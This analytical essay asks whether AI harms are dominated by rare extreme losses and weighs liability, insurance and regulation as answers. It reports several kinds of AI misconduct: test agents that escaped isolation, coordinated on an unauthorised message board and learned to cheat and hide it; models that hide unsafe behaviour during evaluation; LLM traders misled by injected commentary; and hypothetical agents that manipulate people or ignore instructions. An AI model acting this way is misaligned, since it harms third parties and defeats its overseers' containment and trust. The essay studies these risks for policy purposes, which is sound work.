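An outbreak grows if each infected person infects slightly more than one other on average, and dies out if the average is slightly below one. Financial markets can have a similar tipping point. In the 2008 crisis, falling prices forced banks to sell assets, and the sales pushed prices down further.

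Suppose AI trading agents react in the same way, so that every $1 of sales forces another $k of sales. A first sale of $1 million then leads to total sales of

$1 million × (1 + k + k² + …) = $1 million / (1 − k)

The total is $2 million if k is 0.5, $10 million if k is 0.9 and $100 million if k is 0.99. Suppose k changes from day to day, perhaps with the amount that traders have borrowed, and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Total sales will exceed $10 million on one day in 10, $100 million on one day in 100 and $1 billion on one day in 1,000. This is a power law with α = 1, even though the first sale is always the same size and k never takes an extreme value. The fat tail disappears if something keeps k away from 1. For example, if k could never exceed 0.8, total sales could never exceed $5 million.

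Perrier studies tipping points more abstractly. His model reduces an AI system to one number, which might measure how far its behaviour has drifted from what people want. A control variable, which might represent computing power or the intensity of attacks, fluctuates at random. While this variable is below a threshold, the system stays near a safe state and causes no loss. Above the threshold, the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a distant one. Longer jumps cause larger losses. Perrier's theorem equates the chance of a very large loss with the chance that the control variable has passed the threshold by a certain margin. If that were true of real systems, engineers could reduce the risk of catastrophe by keeping the control variable well below the threshold, without having to learn from a catastrophe first.

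The model does not show that losses would have a fat tail, because the paper is inconsistent about the size of the jump. The proof assumes the jump becomes infinitely large as the control variable approaches the threshold from above. If the jump grows as an inverse power of the distance to the threshold, the tail is fat whenever the variable has some chance of landing just past the threshold, much as in the trading example. But in the paper's worked example, the jump grows with the square root of the distance past the threshold, so it is smallest at the threshold, and an enormous loss requires the variable to go far beyond it. The losses then follow a power law only if the control variable does too, so a variable that follows a bell curve would not produce one.

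Perrier calls this a toy model and has not tested it on data. He also does not specify what the control variable would be in a real AI system, so engineers do not yet have anything specific to monitor.

### Attackers who search for the worst case

Suppose an AI system for air traffic control gives a dangerous instruction in one of every million situations, chosen at random. An attacker who obtains a copy and automatically tries 10 million random inputs will almost certainly find one that triggers a dangerous instruction, and can then use that input at the busiest hour of the year. The system's average error rate is still one in a million, but the agency can no longer learn much about the danger from it.

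In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that safety research needs different standards of evidence from the rest of AI research. A test score of 99.9% would be excellent in most of the field, but Navaie thinks the 0.1% of failures is more informative for a safety claim, because the claim has to rule out those failures. Advanced models might also hide unsafe behaviour during tests, so even a perfect score could mislead.

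Attackers can also choose which flaw to use. Imagine a system with 1,000 flaws, where the harm each could cause follows a power law with α = 1.1 and a minimum of $1 million. A flaw picked at random would cause $11 million of harm on average, but the worst of the 1,000 would typically cause more than $500 million. If the harms followed an exponential distribution with the same average, the worst would typically cause about $80 million. Choosing the worst flaw therefore matters most when the possible harms vary enormously. It matters less when the harm is capped, as when somebody takes over one bank's loan-screening model and can cost the bank no more than it has available to lend.

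*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulated a stock market in which language models traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. Ordinarily, the more models there were, the closer the price stayed to the asset's true value, and every trade they made pushed the price toward that value. The researchers then gave every model the same commentary each round, which claimed that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. When language models made up the whole market, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, now traded in the right direction only 42% of the time.

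Someone who had seen only the first result would not have expected the second. The experiment did make the attack easy, since the false commentary reached every trader in every round and included instructions to act on it. Each simulated market also contained only one kind of model. But the researchers separately gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and found that more capable models made more similar choices, even after allowing for the difference between price and true value. Whether the models came from the same company made no significant difference. If that pattern holds more widely, one piece of misinformation could mislead several companies' models at once.

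Attackers also have a reason to prefer shared systems. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, finding a flaw takes the same effort however many firms use the system, but the potential reward grows with each firm. A thousand banks that share one model are therefore a better target than a thousand that each use their own, so people look for shared faults that would otherwise cause harm only by accident.

### What limits the losses

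Engineers can often fix a fault before it does much damage. Trout and colleagues think rapid patching is an underrated advantage of AI, because developers rebuild large parts of the technology every few months and old weaknesses disappear with the old code. But patches do not undo harm already done. CrowdStrike withdrew its update within 78 minutes, but the affected machines had already crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online ten days later.

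Sending updates quickly can also increase the damage. CrowdStrike released new versions of its main software in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but it sent this kind of update to all of them at once so they could respond quickly to new threats. Afterwards it promised to start with a small group of machines and expand gradually. That would have limited the damage in July 2024, but it means some customers will wait longer for protection against a real attack.

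Diversity among systems limits how far a single fault can spread. The CrowdStrike update did not affect Mac or Linux computers, and most AI application developers keep a second company's model ready in case the first fails, according to Trout and colleagues. This backup works well when a provider goes offline, because the failure is obvious. It is less useful against the errors that Kim and colleagues measured, because the second model may make the same mistake and nobody will know to switch.

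Circuit breakers interrupt chain reactions. Stock exchanges suspend trading when prices fall too fast, which would stop the selling in the example above partway through. Trout and colleagues want something similar for AI agents, so that operators could slow down or isolate whole groups of them when they behave strangely. Existing safeguards mostly help individual companies manage heavy traffic.

Nagaraj and Lee prove that no amount of monitoring can reduce the risk of an irreversible disaster. They conclude that regulators should limit dependence on any single model in advance, rather than rely on watching a system and intervening. The proof assumes that nobody can stop the irreversible action once the system has begun it, which is nearly the same as assuming the result. The assumption is reasonable for some harms, such as the release of a pathogen that is already infecting people, but less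 so for trading losses, because an exchange can suspend trading.

Another limit is that the harm from weapons can grow only as fast as people produce them. Software can copy itself a million times at almost no cost, but weapons require materials, equipment and skilled people. The drug-discovery model that Kolt mentions produced only designs for chemical weapons. Somebody would still have to make the chemicals, and every extra tonne would take more materials and time.

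This limit is weaker for pathogens, because only the first batch has to come from a laboratory and the pathogen then multiplies inside its victims. It also gives little protection where AI already controls dangerous equipment. The attackers in the air traffic control example would not have to build anything, since the aircraft are already flying.

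## What the evidence says about the size of AI harms

An attack on air traffic control could cause an enormous loss, but a regulator can't infer from this how much harm such events do in total compared with small ones. The direct way to find out would be to measure the damage from a few hundred serious AI accidents and estimate the tail exponent, but there have been too few accidents. Researchers have instead measured losses in fields that resemble AI, counted AI incidents of every size, surveyed experts, and investigated AI agents that broke into real computer systems.

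### Losses in comparable fields

Data theft is one of the fields closest to AI that has long records. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, analysed 956 incidents between 2000 and 2008, mainly in the United States, in which organisations lost people's personal records. The largest probably exposed more than 90 million records held by the retailer TJX. Above about 70,000 records, the sizes followed a power law with an exponent, α, of 0.7, give or take 0.1. Below that, a thinner-tailed curve fitted better, which the researchers attribute to small thefts missing from the catalogue. The number of incidents grew explosively until July 2006 and then levelled off, but α hardly changed. It was also similar for businesses, universities, government agencies and medical institutions.

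With an α below 1, the average loss is infinite unless losses have an upper limit. In *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015) found a limit of about 200 million records per breach, which was slowly rising. They studied 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records each, from January 2007 to April 2015. Over that period α fell from 0.57 to 0.37, so the tail became fatter. Breaches above 50,000 records accounted for less than 10% of all incidents but more than 99% of the records lost. The researchers had to leave out almost 40% of the incidents because their size was unknown.

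In 2017 Yahoo admitted that a 2013 theft had affected all 3 billion of its accounts, about fifteen times the estimated maximum. The theft happened before the researchers made their estimate, but the public records they used did not include it.

A fault in a shared AI model would hit many organisations at once. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) studied cyber incidents with the same pattern in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*. They used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events with at least two victims. A manual check of 600 claims found four errors. The researchers ranked events by the number of victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from each year, because deductibles and policy limits make insured losses a poor measure of total damage. The four events already known as cyber catastrophes, including the CrowdStrike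 outage, all ranked in the top ten.

The estimated α was 0.74, which means an event ten times larger is about 5.5 times rarer. If that pattern continues, events between $10 billion and $100 billion add about 1.8 times as much expected harm as events between $1 billion and $10 billion, and events between $100 billion and $1 trillion add still more.

The pattern may not continue beyond the losses observed so far. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, fitted the same data slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. The two curves can look almost identical over the observed range of losses, but the lognormal falls faster beyond it. Henderson and colleagues used the power law for their forecast because they wanted a worst case. The power law implies a loss of about $200 billion once every 206 years on average. When they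 repeated the calculation on resampled data, the estimated intervals had a standard deviation of 621 years.

They still found the result reassuring, because five natural disasters in the last 20 years each cost more than $100 billion and insurers survived them. A $200 billion loss every 206 years averages about $1 billion a year. The tail exponent describes how harm is divided between large and small events, not the total harm, so a field with a very fat tail can still cause less harm overall than one with a thin tail.

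These studies also count records or victims instead of money. Henderson and colleagues cite research showing that the loss per record falls as breaches get bigger. If the cost of a breach grew with the square root of the number of records, a breach 100 times larger would cost only ten times more. An α of 0.7 for records would then become 1.4 for money, because α is divided by the square root's exponent, 0.5. The largest 1% of breaches would cause about 27% of the cost, a large share but less than the majority that the second premise requires.

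| What the researchers counted | Events | Tail exponent (α) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records lost per incident, 2000–2008 | 956 | 0.7 | Maillart and Sornette |
| Records lost per large breach, 2007–2015 | 619 | 0.57, falling to 0.37 | Wheatley and colleagues |
| Victims per cyber event, 2020–2024 | over 150 | 0.74 | Henderson and colleagues |
| Deaths per war or mass killing, past 2,000 years | 565 | 0.63 | Cirillo and Taleb |
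| Deaths per epidemic, since 429 BC | 72 | 0.62 | Cirillo and Taleb |

Every exponent in the table is below 1, which somewhat supports the first premise, but less than it seems to, because researchers tend to look for power laws in fields already known for disasters. AI might resemble a field that nobody would think to include. Trout and colleagues, for example, compare AI with electricity, which changed the risks in both factories and kitchens.

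They also doubt that AI only adds more of the existing kinds of cyber risk. Ordinary security software isn't vulnerable to prompt injection. Employees can fall for similar tricks, but an update to a shared model can change every system that uses it on the same day, and no supplier can do that to employees. However, Henderson and colleagues point out that people react to disasters. When the NotPetya attack spread in 2017, companies that had heard about it switched off their computers by hand. AI agents might act too fast for anyone to do this.

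The choice of comparison affects the ceiling more than the exponent. Trout and colleagues put the US losses from the CrowdStrike outage in the tens of billions of dollars and those from COVID-19 at roughly $20 trillion. With an α of 0.7, raising the ceiling from $200 billion to $20 trillion makes the average loss about four times larger. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether AI could help cause a pandemic, which no study of cyber insurance claims can settle.

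### Counting AI incidents

Road safety researchers divide deaths by miles driven, because more driving means more crashes. Trout and colleagues tried something similar for AI. Their incident index averages four series: incidents reported in the press, lawsuits, and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic on abuse they had detected or users had reported. Their usage index combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, the volume of messages and text processed, and what companies spend on access to AI models.

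Both indices start at 1 in 2023. By 2025 the incident index had reached about 3.8 and the usage index about 19.3, or annual growth of roughly 100% and 350%. Incidents per unit of usage therefore fell by about 80%. The researchers recalculated the ratio after removing each series in turn, and then each pair, to see whether any one source of data was responsible for the fall. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions. The exception relied almost entirely on company figures that were partly missing for 2023.

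This check cannot correct errors that all the series share, as the researchers acknowledge. Three annual figures are too few to establish a trend. The incident index counts blocked abuse and unproven allegations in lawsuits alongside harms that happened. Companies that search harder for abuse find more of it, and businesses have good reasons not to disclose failures of their own AI systems. The researchers also suspect that the press reports a shrinking share of incidents as AI becomes routine, which would make the improvement look bigger than it is. The analysis came from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in showing that insurers can cover AI.

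Even if the figures are right, total harm can rise while the harm from each use of AI falls, and the number of incidents nearly quadrupled in two years. The index also counts a banned account the same as a death, so it can't be used to tell whether a few incidents account for most of the damage. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that it has no bearing on how losses are distributed.

The report's evidence about the largest losses comes from individual cases. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, which the airline then had to honour. In 2025 a Minnesota solar company sued Google, saying it had lost tens of millions of dollars in contracts because of false statements in Google's AI search results. Families have also brought a growing number of wrongful death suits against AI companies, and each could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. The report concludes that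 the worst incidents are getting worse, and that losses could become fat-tailed if nobody controls them.

That may be true, but the largest loss on record would probably rise even if the tail stayed the same, because more incidents mean more chances of an extreme one. If the number of incidents grows 3.8-fold, the largest loss typically becomes more than three times bigger when α is 1.1 and nearly seven times bigger when α is 0.7. Maillart and Sornette noticed the same effect in data theft. They calculated that even with a constant number of thefts per year, doubling the length of the record would multiply the total number of stolen identities by about 2.6, so the internet would seem to become more dangerous even though nothing about it had changed.

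The jump from a refund to tens of millions of dollars is much more than sevenfold. But the chatbot case was a famous one from 2022, not necessarily the most expensive, and the later figures are claims that courts had not yet decided. A few memorable cases can show that large losses are possible, but showing that the tail is getting fatter would require the sizes of all the losses, including the unremarkable ones.

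### What the experts expected

Experts can consider dangers that have not yet caused any losses. Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their answers. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

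If governments and companies carried on as they were, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. If governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions, only five risks stayed above 10%, though all 24 stayed above 5%.

These answers imply that most of the expected harm comes from the catastrophic level, at least when measured in money. That level started at $100 billion, and the level below it ended at $10 billion. A 21.5% chance of at least $100 billion contributes at least $21.5 billion of expected harm. The remaining 78.5% contributes at most $7.9 billion, even if every case costs the full $10 billion. The catastrophic level therefore makes up at least 73% of the total. By the same reasoning, it makes up more than half whenever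 its probability exceeds 1 in 11. This reasoning does not work for deaths, because the level below catastrophe extended to a million deaths.

This is weaker evidence for the second premise than it looks because of what counted as a catastrophe. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including a "total surveillance state", and the thresholds for the top level were far from equal. At $10 million per death, the threshold of a million deaths is equivalent to a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold of $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the examples at each level may not be equivalent. The scale also had a gap between levels, so an expert who expected a $50 billion loss had to choose one that was too low or one that was too high.

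The definition didn't require the harm to come from a single disaster either. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after learning that some risks already did more damage than that every year. One expert wrote that it would be extremely difficult to keep the cost of biased AI decisions below $20 billion a year. At that rate, the total would reach $100 billion in five years, enough to count as catastrophic, even if the harm consisted entirely of small losses like the refused loans. The published percentages don't separate this kind of accumulated harm from sudden, extreme events.

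The choice of experts probably raised the estimates. The team invited 826 people from its own database or on other participants' recommendations, and 163 of them completed the survey. It recruited others through professional networks and a public form. People who worry about AI are more likely to volunteer for a survey about its dangers. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each risk, and many of them may have chosen that subject because it worried them. Saeri and colleagues note that subject experts often give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting.

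The survey is also less independent of the other evidence than it appears. Kolt took part in it, and at least five people, including Trout, are credited on both the survey and the insurance report.

A few high answers may also have had a large effect on the means, because the panel disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophes. For example, if nine experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 2% and a tenth put it at 95%, the mean would be 11.3%, although nobody gave an answer near that. It would also be wrong to combine the risks as if they were independent. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but these risks overlap, and a single AI-assisted attack could count under several headings.

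Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for far larger events, such as 800 million deaths instead of one million. A fat tail could explain much of the gap. If α is 0.6, an event 800 times larger is about 55 times rarer, which reduces 21.5% to 0.39%. If α is 1, 21.5% falls to 0.03%. The comparison is rough because the experts were not thinking only about deaths, but it shows that the two sets of figures don't necessarily contradict each other, although both could be wrong.

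### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. METR, a research organisation that investigated the attack, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Also in July, the Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had admitted its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. A malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems.

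These cases can be read as near misses. The agents got past barriers their developers trusted, they reached the computers of people who had not consented, and hundreds of them failed in the same way at the same time. On this view, the damage was small only because of what the agents happened to be looking for. If the target had been a hospital network or an air traffic control system, the same failure might have killed people.

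An essay in Breakthrough Journal describes the incidents as failed tests. OpenAI had deliberately switched off the safeguards used in its commercial products, given the agents impossible tasks and an almost unlimited computing budget, and put them in a poorly secured environment. Agents that cheated without getting caught had earned rewards during training, so they learned to cheat and to hide it. The essay argues that every prominent incident involved models in tests designed to find their limits, and that there is no clear evidence of dangerous behaviour by commercial models with reasonable safeguards. It compares the tests to flights in which engineers push a prototype aircraft until something fails.

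The comparison is partly fair. Tests with the safeguards off can't show how often commercial AI agents will break into other companies' systems, just as flights meant to break an aircraft can't show how often airliners crash. But prototypes are supposed to crash away from the public, and these agents reached real organisations because the developers' test environments failed to contain them. AI can therefore do harm while it is still being tested.

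The essay is also compatible with a fat tail. Its two writers, who say they have no special knowledge of AI, reject talk of machines with their own motives and think the debate pays too much attention to human extinction. But they accept that governments and criminals could use AI to do terrible damage, and that an AI-assisted nuclear war would be unthinkable even if humanity survived. An attack on air traffic control using AI would be consistent with their view.

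The break-ins matter to the size of AI harms mainly because they could be first steps towards something larger. The yearly number of such catastrophes equals the yearly number of break-ins multiplied by the chance that any one of them becomes a catastrophe. Break-ins now happen, but the chance that one becomes a catastrophe is almost entirely unknown. If the four break-ins described above were independent and each had the same chance of becoming a catastrophe, a chance above 53% would have made the probability of all four ending without one less than 5%. Any lower chance, including zero, is compatible with the four break-ins having caused no catastrophe.

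### Four years without a catastrophe

No AI system has caused a disaster like Kolt's aviation attack in the four years or so since OpenAI released ChatGPT. It is tempting to treat this as evidence that the risk is low. If catastrophes happen independently at a constant average rate of λ per year, the probability of none in t years is

e^(−λt)

The chance of four years without a catastrophe falls to 5% when the average rate, λ, is about 0.75 per year. At 95% confidence, the clean record therefore rules out only rates above 0.75 per year, or more than one catastrophe every 16 months. Hardly anybody believes the rate is that high. Ruling out a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 in the same way would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

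The record is weak evidence even against the alarming figures from the Delphi study. A 21.5% chance over five years is a rate of about 0.048 per year, which would give four quiet years a probability of 82%. Someone who initially thought this rate and no risk were equally likely should still give that rate a 45% chance after four quiet years. The record also doesn't help an agency choose between the refused loans and the attack on air traffic control, because four quiet years have a probability above 99% whether the yearly chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000.

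A constant rate is also a generous assumption, because people use AI far more than they did in 2022. If the risk grew in proportion to usage, and usage grew by 350% a year throughout, the most recent year would contain 78% of all the risk so far, and the clean record would rule out only a current rate above about 2.3 catastrophes per year. If the risk instead doubled each year, as the incident index did, the limit would be about 1.6 per year. In both cases, we learn little from the early years because so few people were using AI.

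## Why courts, insurers and trial and error leave extreme losses uncovered

Nobody yet knows how much of the expected harm from AI comes from rare, extreme events. Even so, it could make sense for courts, insurers and engineers to deal with ordinary harm while regulators concentrate on the extreme harm that the others cannot handle.

### Firms that cannot pay

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), the standard analysis of when regulation works better than lawsuits, lists four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

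A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), puts most of this into mathematics. A firm spends x on precautions, which lower the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. Society wants x + p(x)h to be as small as possible. But the firm owns only y, and victims sue with probability q, so the firm minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. The firm takes the right amount of care only if victims always sue and it can pay them in full. Once the possible harm exceeds everything the firm owns, making it larger still has no effect on the firm's decisions.

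Suppose a firm worth $20 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. The firm cannot lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is at most $20 million a year, or 2% of the harm. Suppose a precaution costing $100 million a year would halve the chance of disaster. It would save society an expected $500 million a year but save the firm at most $10 million, so a firm that cared only about money would not pay for it.

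Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Under the negligence rule that most accident law uses, a firm pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. This rule would help a little here, because taking the precaution would free the firm from the whole $20 million instead of half of it, but the firm would still save money by skipping the precaution. Managers also care about their reputations and other people's lives, so the 2% measures the legal threat and doesn't predict how careful the firm will be.

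Shavell's other considerations are less favourable to regulation. Developers usually know more about their systems than a regulator does. In the model, a regulator who cannot tell firms apart must set one standard for all, which is too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous. This problem is smaller if only a handful of companies could cause a catastrophe, because the regulator can then study each one.

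Lawsuits can also be cheaper than regulation, since nobody pays for them until something goes wrong. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* says that courts may therefore be the better choice for very improbable events, whereas supporters of the argument want regulators to handle them. But saving money on inspectors would not justify relying on lawsuits if victims could recover only 2% of their losses.

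In Shavell's model, the best policy usually combines regulation with lawsuits. It sets a lower regulatory standard than would be best without lawsuits, because the threat of being sued pushes the more dangerous firms to do more than the minimum. If firms' assets are small enough compared with the harm, however, that threat has no added effect, and the policy must rely on regulation alone.

### Damages for near misses

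Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks lawmakers and courts could repair the incentive. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he says that courts ask narrow questions about negligence. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Similarly, a developer that ran all the standard tests before releasing a model would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew the safeguards might fail. Weil would apply strict liability, the rule for people who use dynamite or keep tigers, who must pay for the harm they cause however careful they were.

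Strict liability does not help if the firm cannot pay. Weil's solution is to make firms pay for disasters that nearly happened. In his example, a drug company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial, and the system manipulates people into taking part when it cannot recruit enough of them honestly. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. Nobody intended the deceit, and a more cunning system might have behaved well until it could do much greater harm. Weil would therefore add punitive damages based on the catastrophe that the same flaw could have caused. He would also require developers to carry liability insurance. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), a Harvard Law School notice for one of his talks, the required amount rises with a model's dangerous capabilities.

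Weil acknowledges that this works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. The firm that might cause $1 trillion of damage should expect to pay $1 billion a year. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the firm has about one a year, and damages of $1 billion each time would be enough. If there are only ten, it has about one a century and would owe $100 billion for each. It has only $20 billion, so its expected payments would be about $200 million a year, a fifth of the expected harm. In this case, the method needs at least 50 near misses per catastrophe, because the damage is 50 times the firm's assets.

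The court would also have to estimate how likely the near miss was to become a catastrophe. For the break-ins of 2026, almost any estimate up to about one half is consistent with the record, so two reasonable judges could set damages a thousandfold apart. Insurers would struggle with this too. Trout and colleagues note that limiting or banning punitive damages can make a risk easier to insure, so Weil's two remedies partly work against each other.

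Firms might also get rid of the near misses without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil acknowledges this danger in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the proposal. He would award punitive damages only where the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. That is sensible, but the court would have to estimate another thing.

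Lawsuits can't address some risks at all. Weil gives the example of a company that publishes an advanced model. This helps its competitors catch up, which makes the leading companies hurry and take less care. If one of the leaders then causes a disaster, nobody could plausibly sue the company that published the model.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) disagrees with the AI policy writers Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. The two sides disagree less than the title suggests, because Weil accepts that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve AI systems in advance, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines.

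A tax on risk would not require near misses. A firm worth $20 billion cannot pay $1 trillion after a disaster, but it might be able to pay $1 billion a year beforehand, which is the expected harm if the annual chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, points out that taxes based on expected harm do not depend on a firm having large assets. But the government would have to know the probability. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000, the tax would be ten times too high.

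### Why insurers cannot pool the largest losses

Insurers make losses manageable by pooling them. Suppose an insurer sells policies to 10,000 companies, each of which has a 1% chance per year of an AI failure that costs the full policy limit of $50 million. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, costing $5 billion, and will rarely see more than 130. Premiums of $5 billion and a reserve of $1.5 billion would cover the claims in nearly every year.

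Now suppose all 10,000 companies use the same model, and the only thing that can go wrong is a flaw in that model, which has a 1% chance of appearing each year. Expected claims are still $5 billion a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $500 billion in a year when the flaw appears, so it needs a reserve about 330 times as large. If investors want 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the reserve costs about $25 billion a year, and few customers would pay for that on top of their expected claims.

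Fat tails also weaken or eliminate the benefit of pooling risks. When losses are independent and thin-tailed, an insurer that doubles its number of policies doubles its premiums but needs only about 40% more in reserve. If the tail exponent α is 1.1, it needs almost twice as much, so growing barely helps. If α is 0.74, the figure Henderson and colleagues found for victims of cyber events, doubling the number of policies multiplies typical total claims by about 2.5 while premiums only double, so the insurer is worse off. Policy limits protect insurers from this, but customers bear any losses above the limit, or victims do if the customer cannot pay.

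In July 2026, Trout and colleagues predicted that private insurers would offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing less than about $50 billion and virtually none for larger ones. That would mean limited cover for a failure like the CrowdStrike outage and virtually none for an AI-assisted bioterrorist attack. The $50 billion threshold is a rough judgment, and insurers have already survived costlier natural disasters. Even if the firm in the earlier example could buy $50 billion of cover, it and its insurers could pay for only 7% of a $1 trillion loss. The policies now on sale have limits of up to $50 million.

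Insurers are also withdrawing from AI. In March 2026, more than 90% of their exposure to AI agents was in policies that covered AI under general terms without mentioning it. Since January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard US policy wording, has offered clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Large insurers such as W. R. Berkley and Cincinnati Financial have filed their own exclusions, and US regulators have approved more than 80% of these forms.

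The standard insurance exclusion applies to any trained system that can create text, images or code, so it would exclude a chatbot's libel of one person as well as a national disaster. Supporters of focusing regulation on extreme events can't assume that insurers will pay for ordinary AI harm when many are trying to stop covering it.

Trout and colleagues suggest covering the largest AI losses with an arrangement similar to the nuclear industry's. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, backed by a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Each operator had a reason to watch the others because it would share the cost of their accidents. Under a US law, the Price-Anderson Act, ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million of damage from a nuclear accident, the industry collectively covers about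 $13 billion more, and the government covers the rest. The arrangement for AI might also use catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

These schemes are better at paying victims than at preventing disasters. Weil objects that Price-Anderson limits what nuclear companies can lose, which makes sense only if the purpose of liability is compensation. Under an AI scheme of the same size, the industry and its insurers would pay 1.35% of a $1 trillion loss. Trout and colleagues reply that a government that promises in advance to pay can demand safety measures and premiums in return. That is a good reason to make the promise before a disaster, but it also means the government would be reducing much of the risk instead of the insurer.

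### Fixing problems as they appear

Insurers can make an activity much safer if it produces enough accidents to learn from. In the 1970s, about 1 in 10,000 American patients died under anaesthetic. Malpractice insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists began to collect claims, look for patterns and recommend safer practices. Doctors who adopted these practices paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. By the 1990s the death rate had fallen to about 1 in 100,000, and Trout and colleagues report that experts credit the programme with much of the fall.

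John Wentworth argues in *What's Hard About Long Tails?* that this approach cannot work when rare, extreme events cause most of the harm. In his example, a fire insurer prevents 95% of fires but still has an infinite expected loss.

Wentworth's infinite average is a mistake, at least with the figures he gives. He supposes that claims of about $N million arrive every N^1.5 months, which most naturally means that a fire costing more than $N million happens once every N^1.5 months on average. That reading matches his examples of $5 million about once a year and $25 million about once a decade. This is a power law with α = 1.5, so the average is finite. If the smallest fire costs $1 million, there is one fire a month on average, and the average fire costs $3 million. The company's revenue is $2.5 million a month, so it loses an average of $500,000 a month.

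Preventing every fire that costs less than $25 million would cut average claims by 80%, to $600,000 a month, and make the company very profitable. Wentworth seems to have used 1.5 as the exponent of the probability density. That would make α 0.5 and the average infinite, but fires above $25 million would then happen about every five months rather than every ten years.

His conclusion may still be right for a fatter tail. The table repeats the calculation for other values of α, with one fire a month and a minimum of $1 million. The first row caps losses at $10 billion, which a reader of the essay suggested as the total value of the buildings the company insures.

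| Tail exponent (α) | Average monthly claims | After preventing every fire below $25 million | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, capped at $10 billion | $199 million | $195 million | 98% |
| 1.1 | $11 million | $8 million | 72% |
| 1.5 | $3 million | $0.6 million | 20% |
| 2 | $2 million | $0.08 million | 4% |

Wentworth's argument works only if the tail is very fat, though the loss need not be infinite. With an α of 1.5 or more, fixing problems as they appear removes most of the harm.

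In the discussion below the essay, Wentworth accepts that real losses usually have an upper limit, except for threats to humanity's survival. He puts more weight on a second argument, about the number of rare problems rather than their size. Suppose a self-driving car has 100 parts and some failures happen only when six of them interact in an unusual way. There are about 1.2 billion ways to choose six parts from 100 (his figure of a trillion counts each combination many times). Each failure is rare, and fixing one leaves the others, so engineers could work for decades without making the car safe.

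One reader replied that the big technology companies build very complex software this way, by releasing it and fixing the bugs. Wentworth answers that their software is full of bugs, and that if one bug in a hundred killed somebody, lawsuits would have closed those companies years ago. Both are right, but about different products. Companies can learn by trial and error when each error does little harm, and a chatbot that gives bad cooking advice is closer to a search engine than to a system that guides aircraft.

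Wentworth also claims that preventing the mid-sized fires makes things worse by removing the warnings. Another reader pointed to a weakness in this claim by asking how small fires could warn of large ones if they have different causes. If the causes are unrelated, the company loses no useful warnings by preventing the small fires, and if they are related, preventing the small fires properly should also prevent some of the large ones.

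The claim that trial and error leaves extreme losses uncovered is more plausible if engineers fix only the symptom of a failure. Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's files because it ignores instructions that get in its way. The developer could stop it from deleting files without changing its tendency to ignore instructions. The agent would then look safer until it had access to something more important than files. Regulators could ask developers why each failure happened, as well as whether it has stopped.

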